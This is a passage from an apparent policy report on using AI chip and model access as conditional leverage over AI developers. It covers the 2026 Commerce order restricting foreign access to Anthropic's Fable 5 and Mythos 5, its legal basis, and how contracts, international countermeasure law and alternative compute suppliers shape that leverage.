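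McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, argues instead that the US should export no AI chips to China. McGuire calculates that a million H200s would increase the computing power China installs in 2026 by 250 per cent over what Chinese chips alone would provide. The likely buyers have documented ties to the military, and the Commerce Department has few ways to prove their certifications false. McGuire concludes that no policy can allow these sales and still be enforceable and protect national security.

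This argument depends on the purpose of the control. If the US wants to keep a capability from China, a promise of good conduct from Alibaba is a poor substitute for withholding the chips. Complete denial gives up the chance to influence how Chinese developers behave, but the H200 rule barely attempted that. Some of McGuire's fears have not come true, mainly because Beijing kept most of the chips off the mainland. A firm policy of denial can also become something to bargain with later. BIS had a presumption of denial for the H200 until Trump decided to allow its sale.

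Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes rewarding security instead, by keeping strict limits on chips that are easy to smuggle or misuse and relaxing them for chips with built-in protections, such as location verification. Burga wrote the proposal for the January 2025 rules, which let a company in a partly restricted country receive up to 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. The proposal would cut this limit to 200 in the countries where smuggling seemed most likely, but keep the higher limit for certified secure chips. Chipmakers would then have a commercial reason to develop the protections.

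BIS set a precedent for Burga's proposal in 2016, when it exempted sensitive data from ordinary export restrictions if the data met a demanding encryption standard. The large American cloud companies now offer services that comply. In May 2025 Trump scrapped the chip rules that Burga wanted to amend, but the proposal doesn't depend on them. Its main attraction is that the government publishes the condition first and then applies it to everyone, whereas G42 had to negotiate its own terms and still doesn't know what the next condition means. Burga would exclude China and Russia, since a determined state could probably defeat the protections, so the proposal could help with companies in friendly and neutral countries but wouldn't settle the argument over the H200.

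Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggests that chips are less valuable than either side of that argument assumes. Smugglers get around the controls, and developers find ways to do more with less compute, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it built competitive models at low cost. Countries may also gain more from spreading AI through their economies than from training the largest model. Frequent changes in American policy make it hard for allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to plan. The article recommends combining chip controls with compute thresholds, limits on access to finished models and identity checks for cloud customers.

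These are good reasons to expect chip controls to lose value over time, but they don't show that the controls are already worthless in a negotiation. The design-software suspension contributed to a deal within weeks. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in November 2026 that it was "very important for China" to stop the spiral of new American controls. A government that accepted Chatham House's argument might even trade the controls away soon, while China would still offer concessions in return.

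### How unrelated trades weaken a safety condition

Suppose that the US wanted to require foreign developers to have an outside evaluator test each new model, and threatened to cut off their chips if they refused. In the earlier inequality, p and q were the developer's chances of losing access after refusing and after complying. Now add a chance r that the two governments settle its access in a trade negotiation, whatever the developer has done. Let t be the chance that this negotiation ends with the chips cut off. The two chances become

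refusing: (1 − r)p + rt

complying: (1 − r)q + rt

The difference between them is (1 − r)(p − q). In the starting example, the pressure on the developer was $42 million a month and compliance cost it $20 million. If r is 0.3, the pressure falls to about $29 million and the developer still complies. If r is 0.6, it falls to about $17 million and the developer refuses.

The value of t makes no difference, because it raises or lowers both chances equally. Trade deals therefore weaken the safety condition even if they always restore the chips. A developer's reason to pay for testing weakens equally whether it expects its government to win back the chips or expects to lose them in the next tariff dispute.

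A government may decide that rare earths for its factories matter more than a testing requirement it hasn't yet imposed. The US had no safety condition on Chinese developers in 2025, so it gave up none when it restored access to the design software. The US could also trade chips for something that serves the safety aim, such as a Chinese law requiring the tests, which Chinese developers would then have to follow.

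A trade also makes later enforcement harder. Once restored access is part of a truce, cutting off even one developer for unsafe conduct can look like a breach of it. When the US restricted remote access in November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The ministry's suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US was due to expire later that month. An American official who wanted to suspend a Chinese developer's access over a failed safety test would have to consider whether doing so was worth risking a shortage of those metals.

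## Is a suspension lawful, and can it be undone?

If that official cuts off the Chinese developer, the suspension works as pressure only if the government can lift it later. The developer might prefer a court to overturn it. Whichever way the suspension ends, the developer may still be worse off than before. For example, the Commerce Department lifted the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after 18 days, but no court decided whether the order was lawful, and customers didn't get back the weeks they had lost.

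### Letters, rules and statutes

How easily the US government can lift a suspension depends on the legal form it chose. An "is informed" letter is the most flexible, because one department can issue and withdraw it. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that these letters don't need their formal approval. The letter to Anthropic went through no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). BIS also doesn't have to publish a draft and collect comments before issuing one. A second letter is enough to end the requirement. Lutnick reopened Mythos 5 to selected organisations by writing that "a license will no longer be required" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

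A published rule takes longer to write, but BIS can change or pause it without Congress. For example, BIS published a set of export rules on 30 September 2025, then paused them for a year from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025).

Passing or repealing a statute requires both chambers of Congress and normally the president's signature, which can take years. The House passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Its sponsor reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it again in January 2026, 369 to 22, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). It was still not law in November 2026.

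In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The three bills would restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). If they become law, a president could trade those restrictions away for rare earths only where the text allows a waiver. That would make the denial of chips more credible but less useful as conditional pressure, since the officials negotiating with China could not promise on their own authority to restore sales.

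By contrast, a department that suspends access by letter can lift the suspension in an afternoon but send another letter the next day, so the developer has less reason to trust that restored access will last.

### Did export law cover the Fable order?

Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* both accept that export law can cover a model's weights and doubt that it covers ordinary use of the model. Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard piece, which discusses the published text, is more sceptical.

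The weights are the easiest part, since they are the technology itself. But they stay on the server when a customer uses Fable, so a control on the weights would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. Rozenshtein points out that those employees might include the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

For everyone else, the government has to show that using the model is an export. The letter covered both sending the models abroad and "release" of them to foreign nationals. A release inside the United States is a deemed export only if it transfers technology or source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. A Fable user types a prompt and receives an answer, without seeing the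 model's weights, design or source code. The Harvard essay therefore calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release.

Commerce could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model through its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, do this. The essay responds that the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, it argues, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make model access a controlled release.

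The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, because copying a model through its answers may be much more practical than reconstructing source code. Even so, Commerce's argument would better support limits on mass querying than a ban on every foreign user.

Rozenshtein suggests another legal basis. The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer containing a working cyberattack might qualify. A user certainly receives the answer, so this theory avoids the argument over release. However, the published letter restricted the two models by name and didn't identify any outputs or the controlled items they might help someone build. Most of Fable's answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks, so Commerce would also have to justify a total ban as a precaution. Whether it could depends on how well Anthropic's safeguards worked, which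 the two sides disputed.

The provisions that Commerce cited are more problematic. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country, including Canada. The letter didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve. BIS had fairly regularly sent "is informed" letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

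Commerce also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the export rules, that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That section fits a new AI model better and isn't limited to a few countries. But it also requires the government to identify such technologies through an interagency process with public comment. Kessler's testimony that the letter had no interagency review weakens Commerce's reliance on this section, unless an earlier review had covered models like these.

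Anthropic had a possible defence in an exception for software that is already widely available to the public. Anybody could subscribe to Fable, but subscribers received answers, not the software. This weakens the defence, although the same fact is Anthropic's strongest point on the question of "release".

The case for the order was strongest when applied to employees who handled the weights, and weak when applied to the millions of people who might only type prompts.

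### Why the House wanted a new law

BIS had told companies for years that its rules mostly did not cover cloud services. In 2009 it advised that a firm renting out computing power is not the exporter of what its customers produce. In 2011 it added that such a firm needs no deemed-export licences for foreign technicians who can see customers' controlled data. A 2014 opinion held that letting customers use software online, without downloading it, is not an export of that software. Latham & Watkins note that these opinions depended on their facts, but the 2014 opinion describes a service very like a subscription to Fable.

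The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote access as well as exports. The new power would apply when a foreign person uses a network to access an item located elsewhere, and the commerce secretary finds that its use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The sponsors were mainly worried about chips. Representative Bill Huizenga said of Chinese companies, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). But the wording covers any item under US export jurisdiction, so it could well apply to AI models too.

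The House's passage of the bill suggests that existing law does not already cover remote use. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that physical export controls do not apply to remote access. This counts against the Fable order, but not decisively, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt. Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said only that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access. A court would look first at the existing statute, regardless of what members of one chamber later said about it.

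In November BIS acted without waiting for Congress, issuing a rule that requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100s. The rule also treats a change of use as a new transfer, so it can apply to chips that are already installed. BIS had supported the bill, apparently on the premise that it lacked this authority, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule.

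The rule doesn't give the Fable order a legal basis. It controls what happens to physical chips after someone exports them, and Fable's foreign users received neither chips nor a copy of the weights. The rule also removed the Biden-era export classification for model weights, which BIS had already said it would not enforce, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commerce can still control weights by letter, since a letter doesn't depend on a listed classification.

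BIS also now says that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calls this position retroactive, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented compute and many companies believed they were complying. A supplier that followed the published guidance may now have a past violation to report. Developers will probably consider this when deciding whether to trust an American promise of access.

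### What a court can review

Companies usually challenge federal decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which makes agencies invite comments on most new rules and lets judges strike down arbitrary decisions. Congress exempted export controls from both provisions, with narrow exceptions, in section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. In the Pentagon dispute, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California could examine the administrative record behind the government's actions, which she called "slim". A developer challenging an export order could lose that scrutiny, because the Commerce Department might never have to produce such a record.

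A developer can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had to show a Chinese-owned company the unclassified evidence behind a presidential order to sell its wind farms near a US Navy site, and let the company respond. Anthropic, which complained that it had received only verbal evidence, could have made a similar argument. However, a company's claim to future export sales is weaker than its claim to property it already owns.

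The developer can also argue that officials went entirely beyond the power Congress gave them, but this is hard to prove. In 2022 the same court rejected such a claim by FedEx, which objected to penalties for carrying packages it didn't know contained illegal exports. The judges required FedEx to show that officials had plainly exceeded their authority, not just that they had arguably misread the statute. A judge could therefore agree with the Harvard essay about the better meaning of "release" and still uphold the Fable order.

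The closest thing to a court test of the suspension was a customer's lawsuit. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June because its Canadian developers had lost access to Fable 5. It argued that the order went beyond what the export statute allows and interfered with its contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion asked the federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Commerce lifted the order a week later, and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said the case was really about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process, a question the court never decided.

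An order that the government can lift quickly is hard to get before a judge, because federal courts normally dismiss a case once the dispute has ended. There is an exception for short-lived disputes that are likely to recur between the same parties. Anthropic might have qualified, because Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, but Anthropic didn't sue. As a result, Commerce can rely on the same untested legal theory next time.

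### Pressure between states

International law distinguishes retorsion from countermeasures when one government puts pressure on another. Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, such as refusing to license chip sales that no treaty requires. A state may do this without notice and for as long as it likes. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful but is lawful because it responds to an earlier breach by the other state.

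Withholding compute is usually retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, because few treaties oblige a state to supply it. But World Trade Organization rules generally prohibit export bans, and China brought a complaint against the American chip controls on that basis in December 2022. The United States relies on an exception for essential security interests. If the exception applies, the controls break no obligation and need no other legal justification.

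The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. Suppose two states have agreed to make their developers submit to outside tests before each release, and State A has also promised State B's developers a yearly supply of compute. B stops enforcing the tests, and A considers withholding the compute.

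| Article | What it requires | What A would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | The aim is to make the other state comply. The measure is temporary and, as far as possible, lets performance resume | Pause the supply, and avoid steps that would prevent its return |
| 50 | Some duties continue regardless, including those on the use of force, fundamental human rights and the protection of diplomats | Spare compute whose loss would endanger patients in B's hospitals |
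| 51 | The measure is proportionate to the injury, considering the gravity of the breach and the rights involved | Withhold less for one missed test than for abandoning the whole scheme |
| 52 | The state first demands compliance, gives notice and offers to negotiate, though it may act urgently to protect its rights. It suspends the measure if the breach has stopped and a court with binding powers has the case | Warn B and offer talks before the cut |
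| 53 | The measure ends once the other state has met its obligations arising from the breach | Restore the compute when B resumes testing and makes any reparation it owes |

Without the testing agreement, A could not use a countermeasure, because a private developer's reckless release is not normally a breach by its government. A could withhold only what it was already free to withhold.

Article 49 requires reversibility only "as far as possible". According to the Commission's commentary, a state can't always undo every effect of a countermeasure, but inflicting irreparable damage may turn the countermeasure into punishment. A three-month pause in compute probably meets this standard, but a cut that A knows will bankrupt B's only leading developer might not, even if A is willing to resume deliveries afterwards.

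A state could also suspend the treaty itself. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state suspend all or part of a two-party treaty after a material breach, meaning an unjustified repudiation or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If the testing and compute promises were in one treaty, A could suspend both. It would normally have to notify B and allow at least three months for objections, which is slow for an AI emergency, although the period can be shorter in cases of special urgency. If the treaty has many parties, suspending it for everyone requires the agreement of every party except the offender, but a state especially affected by the breach can suspend it between itself and the offender.

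These rules set out what states owe each other, but companies can bear the consequences. In 1978, France stopped the airline Pan Am from flying to Paris with a change to a smaller aircraft in London. The US believed that an air agreement allowed the change, and prepared to stop some of Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The two governments agreed to arbitrate just before the American order was due to take effect, and the arbitrators later found the order not clearly disproportionate. Air France would have lost the flights even though it had broken no rule.

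A developer in that position normally can't enforce the rule on proportionality itself. It has to persuade its own government to take up the claim, and that government may prefer to bargain over something else. An investment treaty can sometimes give a company its own claim. In the 2000s, Mexico taxed soft drinks containing corn syrup and defended the tax as a countermeasure against the United States. American companies with businesses in Mexico sued under the North American Free Trade Agreement. One tribunal rejected Mexico's defence in 2007 because the tax was neither proportionate nor aimed at making the United States comply. Another held in 2008 that a dispute with the United States couldn't cancel rights that belonged to the companies. A developer that only buys chips or rents compute from abroad may have no investment there to protect.

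### Suspension under a contract

The law of countermeasures doesn't bind a cloud company that cuts off a customer for its own reasons. The company's duties come mainly from its contract with the customer, which stays in force during a suspension but not after termination. A customer whose access returns after a suspension therefore gets back its old price and reserved capacity, while one whose contract was terminated needs a new contract, perhaps when no spare chips are available.

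The supplier usually needs a clause that lets it suspend supply, because English law gives no general right to stop performing when the other side is in breach. But under American law, a seller of goods, such as chips, that has reasonable doubts about whether the buyer will perform can send a written demand for proof and, where commercially reasonable, suspend its own performance until the proof arrives. If none comes within a reasonable time, at most 30 days, the seller can treat the buyer as having abandoned the contract.

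The most useful clause for conditional pressure specifies the breach, the notice required, how long the developer has to fix the breach, and what restores access. Thirty days might be fair for a missing test report, but a supplier that sees its servers being used in a cyberattack needs to act at once. A notice period, such as SpaceX's 90 days, does not by itself let the developer keep access by fixing a breach.

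Standard contracts for AI services favour the supplier. Solicitors Journal (2026) summarises research by the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London, which found that many providers can end a contract without cause and suspend service when the law requires it. The contracts often treat a government order as force majeure, an outside event that excuses the provider from performing, but the customer usually still has to pay. These terms may help explain why Legion sued the government and not Anthropic.

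A large customer can negotiate better terms. Those suggested in the journal would require the provider to give proper notice, try to overcome the disruption and resume service quickly, charge less if the customer has to fall back on a weaker model, and take responsibility for obtaining export permits. They would not have kept Fable running, but they would have moved some of the loss to Anthropic.

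A supplier that suspends service without the right to do so is in breach of contract. The developer can claim damages and, if the breach is serious enough, terminate the contract. But liability caps can make damages a weak deterrent. Suppose a developer pays $2 million a month for another firm's model and loses $30 million a month in profit without it. A wrongful three-month suspension would cost it $90 million, but a cap of one year's fees would limit its damages to $24 million. Many contracts also exclude lost profits.

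The developer may therefore want an injunction more than money. In *AB v CD* (2014), a company was about to lose its licence for an online marketplace, and the contract limited the damages it could recover. The English Court of Appeal held that such a limit can itself be a reason to grant a temporary injunction, because the available damages would not cover the real loss. A supplier's low cap on damages may therefore help the developer keep its access while the case continues.

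### What restoration doesn't return

Time is the most obvious loss. Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, so a run that stops for three months can usually continue from the last copy, provided the cloud company hasn't also locked the storage. But training compute has historically doubled every six months, and at that rate leading models would need about 41 per cent more compute by the time the run restarted. After an 18-day pause, they would need about 7 per cent more.

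Anthropic kept its compute in June, so the delay affected sales and work that used the two models. Legion told the court that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion was seeking urgent relief, so it had a strong incentive to emphasize the harm. No published figures show how many customers it or Anthropic lost.

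Restoring access also took longer than lifting the order. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but the company was still working to bring it back to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. Some businesses that had paid to move to another model would reasonably stay with it. A court that orders a government to withdraw a letter can't make those customers return, and a judgment that the order was unlawful doesn't usually compensate the developer for lost sales.

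The suspension also showed customers that they could lose access to their best model in an evening, and lawyers began advising them not to build a critical process around any single model. Before 12 June, developers could have doubted that the government would use its powers this way, and that doubt did not return when the order was lifted. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for sharing new models before release.

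## Does the leverage survive alternative suppliers?

A company that only buys answers from a model can fairly easily avoid depending on one supplier, because several developers sell similar models. A developer that rents hundreds of thousands of chips can't arrange a backup as easily. The share of the loss that alternative suppliers can replace, s in the earlier inequality, therefore depends heavily on what the developer loses. It also depends on whether one supplier cuts the developer off or several do it together.

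### Rented compute

Anthropic gets its compute from many suppliers. The table lists its largest contracts as of October, from the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. TPUs are Google's AI chips, which Broadcom helps design.

| Supplier | Chips | Commitment | Period | When Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs (leased equipment) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
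| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | Google TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only on Google's material breach |
| Amazon | Amazon's Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only on Amazon's material breach |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | On Microsoft's material breach, or for capacity not delivered |
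| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | On missed targets or material breach |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | On missed milestones or material breach |

No single supplier could stop Anthropic's work. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver everything. SpaceX's deal, at $3.1 billion a month, is about 36 per cent of that. Losing SpaceX's compute would seriously harm Anthropic, but most of its compute would keep running.

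Replacing SpaceX's compute would be slow. Anthropic typically buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, while SpaceX will soon be able to leave on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic ordered replacements on the day it received notice and waited the usual time, it would be short of compute for nine to fifteen months. It could rent some compute at short notice, but Anthropic says this usually costs more per unit. Before the contract grew to its present size, the investment research firm PitchBook estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's chips would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, which was two to four months' rent at the time.

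Much of the delay comes from the general shortage. *Future in motion*, by Muppidi and Huang, reports that Amazon and Microsoft have backlogs of customers, and that the companies that can deliver sooner are mostly smaller cloud providers and former cryptocurrency miners that already have land and power. A signed contract doesn't guarantee working chips. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes points out that a data centre also needs permits, a power connection and finished buildings. He says that using several suppliers gives Anthropic some cushion, but a limited one.

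Switching to a different type of chip adds more work. Engineers tune a model's software to a particular chip's memory and connections, so to use another chip they have to rewrite parts of the software, check that the results still match and recover the lost speed. Anthropic has done much of this in advance. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that the company built software to distribute its work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, partly to depend less on any one supplier. A small developer that has used only Nvidia's chips would have to start this work after the cut-off.

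The contracts make switching more expensive. In September Anthropic disclosed that about 80 per cent of its planned infrastructure spending was non-cancellable or payable whether or not it used the compute. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, published by CNA, quotes the company as writing, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." If Google suspended Anthropic without good reason, that would probably be a material breach and Anthropic could leave. But if the suspension was for breaking the terms, Anthropic might have to keep paying Google's minimum while also paying another supplier for replacement compute. Outsiders can't tell which suspensions would count as a breach by Google, because the suspension clauses aren't public.

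Anthropic is also leasing chips directly and paying other companies only for buildings, power and operations. This makes some of its compute more like equipment it holds than a service a supplier must keep providing. Neither Broadcom nor Anthropic can cancel the equipment leases unless the other defaults, so Broadcom has no easy way to suspend them over a safety condition.

### Chips

A Chinese developer that can't buy from Nvidia will usually turn first to Huawei. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Its flagship, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Together, these figures imply that Huawei will produce roughly 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. The Institute for Progress,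 cited by the Hudson Institute, puts Huawei at only 1 to 2 per cent of American production. American production includes more than Nvidia's, so the two estimates are not far apart.

Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. Its planned chip for 2029, the Ascend 980, would still have less than half the performance of the chip Nvidia is releasing this year, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that the company could not meet demand even within China and had no plan for a full international launch. So for now, Huawei is hardly an alternative for a developer in the Gulf or South-East Asia that loses its American chips.

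Switching also takes engineering time. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for some years, but will use Chinese ones, at a higher cost, when they have to. DeepSeek is already moving its software to Huawei's chips.

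Smuggling has supplied much of what Huawei can't. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows how many smuggling operations go undetected. Criminal charges and press investigations alone point to almost 300,000. Developers that buy smuggled chips get genuine hardware rather than a substitute, but the chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

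Chinese companies could also legally rent restricted chips abroad. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider in December 2025 for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. No one has a reliable total for the compute rented this way. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates a ceiling of 9 million H100-equivalents but thinks the real figure is probably near 670,000.

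Epoch AI's figures imply that China had made or legally imported about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If the central estimates are right, smuggling and renting together provided about half of the compute that Chinese developers could use. This helps explain how Chinese models stayed within months of the best American ones despite export controls.

But Washington can still restrict the rented half of that supply, because the chips remain in someone else's building. The rule on remote access took effect on November 19, and Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* describes the first signs of its effects. The Chinese developer Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, missed its expected November release, and a source told Reuters that the rule could delay it into 2027. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, might go from a major release every six months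 to less than one a year if it lost all its overseas compute. The forecasts come from unnamed people and were made within weeks of the rule. If they prove right, renting helped Chinese developers for a few years but also gave the US leverage it did not have over smuggled chips.

### Models

Models are easier to replace. The best substitute for a closed model that its owner might withdraw is an open-weight model, whose quality is usually measured by how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure. The leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

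Other measures give a larger gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average gap at four months in May, up from about three the previous autumn. In October, it put the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that the gap could reach nine months if the US limits on rented compute hold and developers of closed models keep others from training on their models' answers.

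For ordinary work, a few months' lag may not matter much. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Kimi K3 also cost about a third as much to use as Claude Fable 5, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on research by the analyst firm RedMonk. It also says that Chinese models' share of business traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes queries to many models, rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter attracts customers who want to switch models, so the share among businesses generally must be much lower. Still, a developer of ordinary business software could probably carry on after losing any one closed model, while the six-month gap would affect a developer that sells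 advanced security testing.

Open weights offer less protection than they seem to. Kimi K3 is too large to run on a local machine, so a developer that loses both its cloud account and its closed model can't easily switch to it. An open model's maker can also withhold the next version or change its licence. Moonshot tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and K3, and Alibaba limits commercial use of its largest model. In July the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models.

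Since June, security specialists have encouraged companies to build systems that let them swap one model for another. IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* reports advice to keep a mix of leading, older and open-weight models, with some running on the company's own machines. This protects companies that buy models but increases the developer's loss from a suspension, because customers who can switch in an afternoon will do so. Another Commerce Department suspension of Fable would harm Anthropic's customers less than the one in June did, and might harm Anthropic more.

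### One supplier or several

Suppose a developer rents equal amounts of compute from four suppliers. A full cut-off would cost it $100 million a month. Each supplier provides a quarter of that value and can provide only a tenth more in a shortage. The chances p and q are 0.7 and 0.1, as before, and compliance costs $20 million a month.

| Suppliers that cut it off | Loss before replacement | Share replaced (s) | Pressure | Decision |
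|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $25 million | 30 per cent | 0.6 × 0.7 × 25 = $10.5 million | Refuses |
| Two | $50 million | 10 per cent | 0.6 × 0.9 × 50 = $27 million | Complies |
| All four | $100 million | None | 0.6 × 100 = $60 million | Complies |

If a second supplier also withdraws, the pressure on the developer more than doubles, because the developer loses that supplier's compute and can no longer use the supplier to help replace what the first one withdrew. The table probably overstates the effect of a single cut, since a developer that lost a quarter of its compute would drop its least valuable work first.

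Competing suppliers would find it hard to organise such a cut themselves. Each would gain by quietly taking the customer that the others had dropped, and an agreement to refuse a customer might break competition law. Suppliers also have different interests in the developer. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, so a cut would lose them money, but they also sell rival models and might welcome its difficulties. Anthropic warns investors that its big cloud suppliers' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

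The type of chip also affects which suppliers would be reluctant to withdraw compute. A supplier with spare Nvidia chips can offer them to almost any developer. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA notes in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* that TPUs are harder to lease again because fewer companies use them. Google and Broadcom might therefore hesitate longer than SpaceX before giving up Anthropic's rent.

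A government can order several suppliers to act at once. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and all five are American. If it had been lawful, Hegseth's contractor boycott could have made three of them drop Anthropic at the same time.

### How a shared input holds suppliers together

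Washington can also bind non-American suppliers, because they need Nvidia's chips too. Suppose two data-centre companies in Malaysia both rent computing power to Moonshot. If only one stops, the other gains the business. But both need Nvidia's next generation of chips, and Nvidia needs an export licence to sell to them. If the US makes the licence depend on dropping Moonshot, a company that takes over the other's business with Moonshot risks its own future chip supply.

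In outline, the November rule requires operators that already provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies to get a licence within 90 days or face restrictions on future exports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. The Commerce Department also threatens measures against countries that tolerate evasion. In effect, the department uses a conditional threat against suppliers to get them to cut off the developers.

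Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon have competing AI chips, but all four rely on TSMC to make them. Using four types of chip therefore protects Anthropic in a dispute with Nvidia, but offers hardly any protection against a government that can influence TSMC. The US has that influence because TSMC depends on American chipmaking equipment and software, and US export rules can apply to foreign products made with them.

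Such a coalition is easiest to hold together when it has few members and they all still want something from the government that leads it. Threatening to withhold more chips is less effective against an operator in Malaysia that already has all it needs. The rule has also left data centres in the region with unused capacity, Tom's Hardware reports, citing Bloomberg, and their owners have loans to repay. Some owners may split their Chinese business across unconnected sites to keep each below the rule's limit. Each site would be too small to train a leading model, but a developer could serve paying customers from several of them.

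Deception also weakens the leverage, because a supplier can refuse a customer only if it knows who the customer is. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

Japan and the Netherlands agreed to control exports of chipmaking equipment alongside the US, so their companies give up sales to China. The two governments have less reason to accept that loss if the US relaxes its own controls in return for a fee or a trade concession. A Dutch defection would also do more lasting damage than a Malaysian one, because China could use the machines to make its own chips for years.

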